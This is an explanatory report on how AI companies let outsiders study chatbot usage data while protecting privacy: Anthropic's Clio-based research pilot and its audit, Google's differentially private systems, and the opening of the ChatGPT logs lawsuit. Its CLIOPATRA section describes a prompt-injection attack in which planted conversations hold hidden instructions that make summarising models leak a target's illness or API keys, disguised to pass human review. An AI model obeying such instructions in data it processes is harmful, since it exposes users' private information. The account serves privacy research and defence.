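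Research on attacks has mostly left group privacy aside. The 2024 review mentions it but, as is common in the field, focuses on the confidentiality of individuals' data. In the projects that did address group privacy, people had to judge what a table might be used for. Adding more noise wouldn't have fixed Data-Pop Alliance's planned maps of domestic violence, for example, because any map accurate enough to be useful could also have stigmatised the residents.

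## Outside researchers query Claude conversations: Anthropic's 2026 pilot

AI companies regularly publish reports on how people use their models, but outsiders have had no way to check them. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, who complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Researchers who want to ask their own questions can turn to public collections of conversations, but these lean towards casual use.

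In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot closer to OPAL. Three outside groups designed studies of Claude conversations, Anthropic ran them on its own servers, and the groups received only aggregate results. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The main technical difference from OPAL is that a language model reads the records instead of a short program.

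### How Anthropic Insights works

The studies used Anthropic Insights, which the company called Clio until 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. A researcher writes a list of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, and Claude answers most of them for every conversation in a sample. A simple program computes the few that don't need Claude, such as the number of messages.

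Suppose a researcher who studies employment writes the facet "What decision about their job is the user trying to make?" and the sample includes the conversation about the Leeds depot from the invented log entry at the start. Claude, instructed to leave out private details, reads the conversation and answers in one sentence: "The user is deciding whether to sign a settlement agreement with an employer." If Claude follows the instructions, its answer already omits the city, the epilepsy and the manager.

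The system then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means groups the answers by assigning each one to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. The Leeds answer might be grouped with 600 others about settlements and redundancy offers.

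Anthropic next removes groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the minimum were 50 accounts, it would remove a group of conversations from nine dockers deciding whether to join a strike. Anthropic also merges some small groups, so the dockers' conversations might instead appear in a larger group about industrial action.

Claude looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details. In this example, the title might be "Weigh a settlement or redundancy offer". Finally, a model reads all the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. The system can also arrange thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.

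If a facet has fixed options, such as low, medium or high urgency, the system just counts the answers. It can also combine facets, so the researcher could see what share of the settlement conversations were urgent.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that free-text descriptions make it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy. Like OPAL, the system therefore relies on several imperfect layers of protection. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions. In a separate accuracy test, the system sorted 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats into the right broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing.

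Anthropic's safety investigators use a different version of Clio, which has no minimum group size and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. They used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules. In research use, however, employees can't access raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. Outside researchers got the research version, which Tamkin and colleagues say can't find rare behaviour such as a single case of extreme misuse.

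### From proposal to results

Anthropic chose three partners: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that they had expertise the company lacked, and that it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt. Choosing partners this way is sensible for a pilot, though it probably wouldn't include the company's harshest critics.

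Anthropic also paid for all the runs on Claude data and, where needed, for the partners' trial runs. The Stanford write-up, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), credits a seed grant from the university as well.

Work began in February 2026. Each group signed an agreement that let Anthropic review the group's work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break the usage policies, Anthropic's confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the groups were free to publish, even if their findings were inconvenient for Anthropic.

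Each group submitted a proposal and a set of facets, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put the facets into a form the system could use. Anthropic then ran the facets on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because the partners could read those conversations, they could compare them with the model's answers and revise their questions. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version before the full run.

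Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 conversations on the Claude.ai website, and METR got results from about 250,000 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026. Stanford's ran from 25 April to 9 May. METR's spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after.

The pilot covered only people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, not Team, Enterprise or API customers. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how companies use Claude or about the software they build on it.

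After each run, Anthropic's staff read every group description before the partner saw it. They shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They told the partners which groups they had changed and why.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of conversations | Claude.ai | Claude.ai | Claude Code |
| Groups redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
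| Conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic removed entirely, because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

Shao and colleagues describe the redactions differently. They write that, before sharing the data, Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, which would mean that Stanford's figures exclude known misuse. Anthropic's account seems more likely, because removing 4.28% of 250,000 conversations would have left about 239,000, but Stanford's results cover 249,834. Anyone who uses the data to estimate how common misuse is will need to know which account is correct.

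The partners had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their description of its methods. It has since published the exact results the partners received, so other researchers can redo the analysis, though they can't check how accurately the model interpreted the conversations. The Commission's 2020 project never released its matrices in this way.

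### What the three groups found

Stanford published its full write-up in November. The researchers asked Claude to rate each task by how hard a mistake would be to undo, how many people it would affect and how much damage it could do. Of the conversations with a task to rate, 56% were at least "consequential", which mostly means the work affected other people or was hard to reverse. Legal and financial questions had the highest stakes.

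Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations, which is too high. The 56% applies only to the 66% of conversations that had a task to rate, so it is about 37% of the total. The paper's figures for the most serious category support this reading. That category made up 12% of the rated conversations and 7.8% of the whole sample, and 12% of 66% is 7.9%.

In 72% of conversations, people directed the work and Claude assisted. About half contained friction, such as a vague request or a model error, and users tried to fix the problem in 79% of those. Shao and colleagues also report that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations, again excluding a large group, the 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. That is 47% of the whole sample.

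Oxford and METR have so far released only early results, through Anthropic's announcement. The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment were similar to those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

These are correlations, and the same model, Claude, rated both sides of each conversation. It might rate both the user and the assistant as warm because the exchange is cheerful, so part of the pattern could come from the ratings.

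METR wants to know how much time coding agents save. Its earlier work, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the estimated time it took with AI, so a task that would have taken six hours but took two has a savings factor of 3. In the pilot, Claude estimated the time without AI, and early results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones.

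METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from a previous study of developers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every savings factor would be doubled. A constant error like this would cancel out in a comparison between two models, so METR's finding about newer models is probably more reliable than any absolute figure.

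### The Imperial audit

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London and asked the team to identify users. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It also had a threat model, which set out the harms the system must prevent and what an attacker can do.

Anthropic's threat model lists four harms. An attacker might link a named person to a conversation, learn a sensitive fact about someone, expose the members of a small group such as a local congregation, or discover an organisation's secrets. Anthropic bases the attacker on the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder" standard, which describes a competent person who uses any publicly available source. Anthropic assumes that the intruder also has the most capable AI models.

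An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Narrowing a group to 20 real people would matter little if they had asked about swimming, but a lot if they had asked how to end a relationship.

For its definition of anonymous data, Anthropic used three criteria from EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's privacy regulators. It adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July to update an opinion from 2014, and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Anthropic explains the criteria as follows:

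| Criterion | What it requires | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | no combination of attributes is unique to one person | only one user in the results is a beekeeper asking about bankruptcy in Welsh |
| No linkage | nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere | a description repeats a sentence from someone's public blog |
| No inference | the data support no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual | everyone in a recognisable group of ten asked about the same illness |

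Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis but may still turn out to be anonymous.

Under the draft, whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them, even though the hospital knows who the patients are. If the institute were working on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's knowledge would count.

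Results need stronger privacy protection when they are published. The draft cites an EU court case about a press release, in which the judges had to consider what investigative journalists could find out. Anthropic let anyone download the pilot's results, so it had to consider far more capable readers than three research groups with contracts.

The draft also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that an organisation collecting people's personal data must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. An AI company that planned to give an auditor conversations with names removed would therefore probably have to tell its users in advance.

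The Imperial team didn't identify any users or find a violation of the threat model. However, it linked one group, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project, because the description contained phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since it exposed no identifiable person, small group or organisation. But the link shows that such details can survive every layer of the system. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and itself run the team's linking method on future releases.

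The audit is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify people from these particular results. The evidence is weaker because the only detailed account of the audit comes from Anthropic, which also wrote the threat model and updated it after the test. The team attacked only finished results, so it didn't test whether someone could expose a target by planting conversations in the sample. Anthropic considers this impractical because an attacker wouldn't know the study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and several reviews. However, researchers have published an attack on Clio that relies on planted conversations.

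One of Anthropic's exceptions is also debatable. Suppose the results for a group of 100 conversations show that 70% involved low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the count for high frustration because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it is 1. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm unless it leads to one of the four disclosures on its list. This is a reasonable judgement about risk, since knowing that somebody was very frustrated rarely identifies anyone. But deducing the count arguably isolates a record, in which case the draft guidelines would require further analysis of the results.

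### Answers that nobody could check

Anthropic gave its partners, and later the public, a guide to how the measurements can go wrong. Many of the problems come from how a facet is worded. If the wording implies that every conversation has a certain feature, Claude will find that feature even where it is absent. In Anthropic's example, the facet is the user's attitude to running, and Claude decides that someone who wants book recommendations must dislike running because they prefer to sit still.

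This is most serious when the question is about harm. If Claude is asked what the assistant did wrong, it will find some fault even in a good conversation, and the results will show problems everywhere. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations, and Stanford's facets did both.

The descriptions can exaggerate too. Claude writes them under instructions to prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff notice real problems. But Claude can describe ordinary legal help as "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic warns against using these groups to estimate how often a harm occurs.

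Group sizes are also unreliable because two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. The model words its answers differently each time, and the boundaries between topics are rarely clean. Each conversation can also belong to only one group per facet, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories for counting and the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

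The published accuracy figures don't settle these doubts, because they come from facets about the topic of a conversation. The Oxford study depends on judgements about the model's behaviour and the user's emotions, and Anthropic did not validate the system on those in that paper.

Normally a researcher would read a few hundred conversations to see how often the model was right. Anthropic's own researchers can't read conversations for research either, but they can revise a question over several weeks and compare the results. The partners couldn't revise their questions this way, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to test their questions on WildChat instead, and some that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

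To prepare, Stanford's researchers labelled 10 WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared their labels with a Claude model's. The labels agreed only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers refined the questions until agreement on the same conversations reached 100%. Because they had tuned the questions to those conversations, the perfect score was weak evidence of the model's accuracy. Even if the model had labelled 10 new conversations correctly, its true accuracy could still have been as low as 74%, because a model with that accuracy gets 10 out of 10 about 5% of the time.

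They also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread over the available categories. Their measure was normalised entropy,

H_norm = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

where K is the number of categories and p_k is the share of conversations in category k. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. Task criticality scored 0.75. The test can reveal a useless question that always gets the same answer, but it can't show whether the answers are correct. A model that chose labels at random would score close to 1.

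In METR's earlier study, the author could read 100 messages that the software had classified as typed by a person and confirm that there were no obvious mistakes. METR couldn't do this check in the pilot because it couldn't read any of the 250,000 conversations.

### Who controlled the questions and answers

OPAL's design gave outsiders more say than Anthropic's pilot did over which questions were acceptable, and it let its users get answers without the operator's staff reading them first.

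| | OPAL's design | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question | developers write a program, and users choose from a library | the partner writes questions in ordinary language, with technical help from Anthropic |
| Who approves it | scientists, engineers and a local ethics body, with the operator free to refuse | Anthropic's research, legal and privacy staff |
| Who runs it | the operator's platform, when an authorised user asks | Anthropic's staff |
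| Who sees the result first | the user, after automatic checks | Anthropic's staff, who can redact it |
| Who outside the company has a say | the ethics body, and the privacy authority through a steering committee | nobody had to approve a study, though Imperial tested the results before publication |

Anthropic's tighter control made some attacks much harder. The partners couldn't submit hundreds of slightly different questions and compare the answers, as an attacker on Diffix could. Each study also had its own random sample, so subtracting one study's results from another's would reveal very little. Anthropic says it would reconsider the risks if several studies used the same sample or researchers wanted to follow users over time.

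Anthropic says the pilot was slow and resource-intensive, which makes it hard to expand. Computing was probably a small part of the expense. Tamkin and colleagues put the price of an example run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81 in 2024, although a study with many facets would cost more. Staff time is harder to reduce, since people helped design each study and read every group description. OPAL's automatic checks could have handled many more requests, but they only had to check numbers.

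A program is also easier to inspect than a question for a language model. An engineer can read an OPAL function, run it twice on the same records and expect the same answer before any noise is added. Anyone can understand an Insights facet, but its meaning depends on how a particular version of Claude interprets it, so a reviewer who approves its wording knows less about what the system will measure than one who approves a function. A future programme could at least test each facet on conversations from consenting Claude users, which outside researchers could read and label.

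Anthropic was open about how it used its control, and by publishing the results it gave outsiders something that OPAL's testers never had. But Anthropic itself selected the researchers, supplied the sample, ran the model and had the final say on redactions. Its contracts protected the partners' freedom to write about the results they received, but gave them no right to results it withheld. That was tolerable for a study of how people learn or feel while using Claude, but auditors might need a right to challenge such decisions.

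Users had even less influence. OPAL's councils were only advisory, but they gave people outside the company a chance to object to a study before it started. Anthropic's threat model leaves most concerns about groups to "study design and approval", and in the pilot Anthropic's own staff approved the studies.

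## Attacks on AI usage summaries, and Google's systems with formal guarantees

Anthropic Insights relies on several imperfect layers of protection instead of a formal privacy guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) fed their own conversations into a copy of the system, which then revealed the illnesses of some simulated patients. Google has built alternatives that use differential privacy. They resist this attack better but lose a lot of detail. Kairouz works at Google and co-wrote three of the papers on these alternatives, so he has some interest in showing that informal protection fails.

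### How planted conversations exposed an illness

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a local copy of Clio, as Anthropic Insights was then called, without using Anthropic's live service or its users' data. They gave the copy 1,000 random conversations from WildChat and one target, a medical conversation that a Claude model had written from a synthetic patient record. The target included the patient's age, gender, symptoms and illness. They repeated the attack for 100 such targets.

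The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, as a friend or colleague might, and has a list of 47 possible illnesses. The attacker also knows that the system deletes any group with fewer than 50 conversations, and can read the published descriptions of the groups that remain.

The attacker plants 49 conversations that mention the same age, gender and symptom, hoping that the system will group them with the target's. The system only shows groups with at least 50 members, so if this group appears, the attacker can infer that the target's conversation is probably in it.

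The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions to the models that process them, a technique called prompt injection. Some instructions get the model that reads each conversation to pass the planted text on unchanged. Others get the model that describes the group to mention the patient's illness. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for the known age and symptom to find the illness.

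A minimum group size normally hides each person among many others, but in this attack the other 49 conversations all belong to the attacker. The privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, wrote in *Research highlight* that experts had known about this weakness for decades, though the use of prompt injection was new.

### How often the attack worked

Annamalai and colleagues ran the copy with four families of models. In the results below, the attacker guesses an illness only after finding a matching description.

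| | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets grouped with the planted conversations | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Targets for whom the attacker named an illness | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| Named illnesses that were correct | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen. Claude's 17% is a better guide to Anthropic's system, since Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The attacker's certainty matters as much as the success rate, though. A Claude model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of targets, but nobody could have told which of its guesses were right.

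Two of Clio's layers did poorly. The Claude model that reads each conversation is instructed to leave out personal information, but it still passed on the illness for 49% of targets and the age for 22%. Clio's instructions mention names, addresses and similar details, so a model could reasonably treat an unnamed person's illness as harmless. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's broader privacy claims cover such facts. They have a point, because a relative could recognise someone from an age, a gender and a few symptoms.

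The other weak layer was the model that checks finished descriptions for private information. The researchers left it out of the main runs and tested it separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed an illness. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, often because they contained no names or places.

A person might still notice a strange description, and Anthropic's staff read every one in the 2026 pilot. The researchers therefore disguised the attack so that the description looks like an ordinary request for help with an academic paper. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the system used Claude, the disguised version worked for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version.

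Another test extracted API keys, which work like passwords for software, from 56 of 100 invented coding conversations. This result is less convincing because the invented users had asked for the key to appear unaltered. Few real users would ask for that, and the request probably helped the key get through the first layer.

Larger samples made the attack much less effective. With Claude and five known symptoms, the attacker named an illness for 26% of targets in samples of 1,000 conversations, 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000. In the largest test, the attacker named only two illnesses, both correctly. Anthropic's pilot used samples of about 250,000, so the rate would probably be lower still. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of users with certainty is a serious breach, which is fair for a system that promises to protect every user.

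### Could someone do this to Anthropic?

Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for what it would gain, given the undisclosed dates, the random sampling and the reviews. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the study, or an acquaintance of one, could know the question and the design in advance. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher, but only one who hides a harmful request in the study's design, which a trial run on WildChat should expose. A researcher could also submit an honest question and plant conversations separately, and a trial run wouldn't reveal that. The Imperial College audit doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it didn't test planted conversations.

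Random sampling would make the attack difficult even for an insider. Anthropic hasn't published its sampling rate, but if it is one conversation in 400, the attacker would need to plant roughly 20,000 conversations (49 × 400) to get 49 into the sample. The target's own conversation would also have to be sampled, and the attacker can't improve the 1 in 400 odds of that at that rate. The system would then have to group the target with the planted conversations, which happened for only 5% of targets in the Claude test with 100,000 conversations. The attacker's overall chance would therefore be at most 1 in 8,000 (1/400 × 1/20).

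Planting more conversations is of limited help to an attacker because the model that describes a group receives only about 50 of its conversations. If 1,000 planted conversations reach the sample, the target's conversation has about a 5% chance of being among those 50.

The researchers answer that planting conversations on a huge scale is realistic. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious actors routinely send Claude enormous numbers of conversations. An attacker who didn't care which user they exposed could also target many people at once, though nobody has tested that version of the attack.

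Anthropic is probably right that its pilot was safe from this attack. But the safety came mostly from randomly sampling a small part of a very large volume of traffic, which an audit might not be able to do. If an auditor asked for a summary of every conversation that a classifier had flagged as a cyberattack in one week, an attacker would need to plant only 49 conversations that the classifier also flagged. The summary would be certain to cover the target's conversation if the classifier had flagged it.

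Desfontaines thought that sampling and restricted access might make differential privacy unnecessary for Clio, but objected that Anthropic's original privacy analysis didn't rely on either. He wrote this when Clio's results mostly stayed inside the company. Since then Anthropic has published the pilot's results, and its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) invites other researchers to express interest. The larger minimum group sizes that Anthropic plans would make attacks harder. If one conversation in 400 is sampled, a minimum of 1,000 would raise the number of conversations an attacker needs to plant from about 20,000 to about 400,000.

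### Urania: descriptions written from noisy keywords

Google's Urania limits what any one conversation can contribute, so its protection doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and the system turns the summary into an embedding, much as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, with enough noise that no single conversation can noticeably move them. The system then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
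3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that fall below a minimum.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model writes the group's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

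If the conversation about the Leeds depot were grouped with hundreds of others, the system might release the keywords "employment", "contract" and "negotiation". The model could then write "Negotiating the terms of an employment contract". Even if "epilepsy" were on the list, this one conversation could add only 1 to that keyword's count. Hidden instructions in planted conversations could raise the counts of keywords the attacker chose, but they couldn't make the target's conversation add more than 1 to any count.

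The list of keywords needs protection too, because including an unusual word could reveal that somebody had used it. Google's researchers therefore built the list either from public conversations or with another differentially private step.

Urania's guarantee is slightly weaker than the one defined earlier for simple counts, because it adds a small allowance, δ (delta), such as 1 in 100,000, for cases where the usual limit doesn't hold. Its total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for its separate steps.

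Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. The last column below gives the share of topics in the simplified Clio's descriptions that Urania also captured. The totals include an epsilon of 1 for group sizes and 1 for the list of keywords.

| Name of the setting | Epsilon for grouping | Epsilon for keywords | Total epsilon | Topics captured |
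|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no noise | no noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Much of the damage came from the grouping step, because the noise put some group centres where there were hardly any conversations. Between the two loosest private settings, the number of descriptions fell by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but couldn't tell which. This would be a serious problem for an auditor, who wouldn't know whether a topic was missing because nobody had raised it or because the noise had removed it.

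Even the "high privacy" setting is weak by the usual standards. With an epsilon of 5, an attacker who was 50% sure that a conversation was in the data could, in the worst case, become 99% sure.

Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report that a language model acting as judge preferred the private descriptions to the non-private ones up to 70% of the time. They suggest that relying on common keywords makes descriptions more focused. But both kinds scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

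The evidence that Urania protects people better is also mixed. Knop and Liu tried to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, their attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. This mostly shows that the attack was weak, since it barely worked on the unprotected system either.

Annamalai and colleagues gave Urania a harder test by using the list of possible illnesses as its keywords. At an epsilon of 25, between 15% and 51% of the illnesses the attacker named were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on the descriptions. At an epsilon of 50, accuracy rose to between 58% and 100%.

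The result at an epsilon of 25 is encouraging, but the formal guarantee is too weak to explain it. An epsilon of 25 allows an output to be about 72 billion times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. The noise worked well against this particular attack, but someone may find a better one.

Urania also protects individual conversations rather than users. For someone with ten conversations about the same illness, a total epsilon of 5 becomes 50. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. Capping the number of conversations per user would help, but it would discard data from the heaviest users, who may be the ones an auditor wants to study.

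### Hiding the records from the company too

Urania protects the published results, but the company that runs it can still read the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate Google design that prevents this for data on people's phones. It combines differential privacy with trusted execution environments, the protected parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running.

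Google uses the design in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or something else. If a user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts before uploading them. The phone also attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data and the epsilon they must use.

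A separate service, running in its own trusted execution environment, holds the decryption keys and gives them only to programs that the policy allows. A small language model from Google's Gemma family runs in another protected environment and sorts each transcript by topic. The system clears the model's memory after each upload, counts the topics and adds noise. Google's staff see only these noisy totals.

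Google has published the source code and records the approved programs in a public log. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the key service and the policy appear in that log, so Google can't secretly give one user a weaker policy than everyone else. The key service tracks how often each upload has contributed to a result. An operator who restarted the service to erase that record would also erase the decryption keys.

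Developers can change the question they ask the model as often as they like without changing the policy. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that even a question designed to single out one user would be safe, because the system adds noise to the totals whatever the model answers. This is an advantage over Anthropic's pilot, where staff had to review every facet and description.

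Lagzdin and Ramage give an epsilon of 1 per user for Recorder, but Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two statements agree only if each user makes one upload in the period the guarantee covers. Cheu and colleagues warn that anyone who wants weekly protection per user has to schedule uploads accordingly. They plan to let the system combine a user's uploads before it adds noise.

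The system also limits how much each upload can add to the totals. A low limit throws away data and a high one requires more noise, but analysts can't look at the data to choose a good value. The system therefore sets aside some uploads and uses them to estimate a limit that about 83% of them would stay within.

That estimate needs noise as well. Cheu and colleagues describe an attacker who mixes one person's upload with 99 fake ones, chosen so that the limit depends entirely on whether that person's upload falls into one category or two. Without noise, the attacker could work out from the limit whether the person belonged to an embarrassing category. As in the attack on Clio, the attacker supplies most of the data that appears to come from a crowd.

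The operator might still learn something from the length of the encrypted data, the time a program takes or the way it uses memory. The design also assumes that the chip manufacturer doesn't collude with Google, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge known weaknesses in current hardware. Outsiders can't verify that Google deletes the uploads on time.

The design would help an auditor less than it helps Recorder's users. An AI company that stores readable chats still has them after a protected program has analysed a copy. The design also doesn't stop an operator from adding fake uploads. Differential privacy still protects users if that happens, but a company could make misuse look rarer by adding thousands of fake, harmless conversations.

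### Two million conversations about images

In November 2026 Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, a much larger study that used Urania. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups without looking at any images or individual prompts.

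The groups covered social media trends, marketing, online shopping, education and architecture. In nearly 80% of conversations in the social media groups, users asked for images that included people. These users started over with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change.

The total epsilon was at most 0.04 per conversation, far lower than in Urania's first tests. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference, because a conversation outside the sample can't affect the results. If each conversation has a probability q of being in the sample and the analysis has an epsilon of ε, the epsilon for the whole procedure is

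ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

Sampling one in 400 conversations lowers an epsilon of 2.8 to about 0.04, but only if nobody can find out which conversations were sampled. Sampling also makes Anthropic's results safer, but the formula doesn't apply to them because Anthropic's analysis has no epsilon.

At an epsilon of 0.04, an attacker who began with even odds about one conversation could become at most 51% sure. For a user with 50 image conversations, the epsilons add up to 2, and the attacker could become at most 88% sure. This is still much better protection than in Urania's early tests, and it shows that strong formal privacy is practical for common uses of a very popular product.

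The study's accuracy is harder to judge because Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't compare the model's classifications with the conversations. They therefore treat the results as showing directions and rankings rather than precise values. They also removed groups of fewer than 50 conversations. For social media, they kept only groups that matched trends they already knew from the press, blogs and social media, so this part of the study could confirm known trends but not discover new ones.

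### SHIP and the cost of answering specific questions

Urania looks for whatever topics are common, so it is poorly suited to answering a specific question. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of analysts' questions. A model uses the list to select which attributes of a conversation to record, such as the task and the kind of answer the assistant gave.

For each attribute, SHIP builds a tree of categories from broad to narrow. Some categories come from the conversations and have to pass a noisy threshold, while a model generates others from general knowledge. After classifying the conversations, SHIP publishes a table of artificial records with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. Analysts can run as many further queries on this table as they like without using more of the privacy budget, because the queries don't touch the real data.

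Chen and colleagues compared SHIP with Urania and two simpler methods that use a single level of categories. One of the simpler methods finds its categories in the data, as Google's design for Recorder can, and the other gets them from a model beforehand. They tested how often a model could answer factual questions about WildChat using only each system's output.

| Correct answers | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 5 | Epsilon 10 |
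|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | 63% | 53% | 59% |
| Single level, categories from the data | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Single level, categories set in advance | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| Urania | 6% | 7% | 7% |

SHIP did best at the strictest setting, so noise probably wasn't the main source of its errors. WildChat is large enough to absorb a lot of noise, and mistakes in choosing categories or classifying conversations may have mattered more. The comparison somewhat favours SHIP, because it was the only method designed for this task and the reference answers used three levels of categories, as SHIP did. SHIP's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so heavy users again get less protection.

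Rare topics remain a problem. A category that SHIP finds in the data has to exceed a threshold of

τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ is 30 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 144. A topic with 200 conversations would pass about 97% of the time, but one with 40 would pass only about 3 times in 10,000. Adding more attributes or levels splits the budget further and raises the threshold. The model might suggest the missing category anyway, but noise on this scale would make a count of 40 unreliable.

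SHIP also handled sequences poorly. When Chen and colleagues asked which topics people moved through in a conversation, the published table contained too many short paths and missed the longer ones, even at an epsilon of 10. A particular sequence of five topics is usually rare, even though each topic may be common. An auditor looking for people who approach a dangerous request through a series of harmless ones would have the same problem.

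## Legal orders for AI logs: the ChatGPT case and regulators' powers

Anthropic and Google decided for themselves what outsiders could learn from their users' conversations. OpenAI had much less choice in a New York copyright suit, where the court made it give its opponents about 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say OpenAI copied millions of articles to build its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats those articles to users. OpenAI says that training on articles is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The logs matter mostly to the claim about repetition, because they show what ChatGPT told users.

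### The order to keep deleted chats

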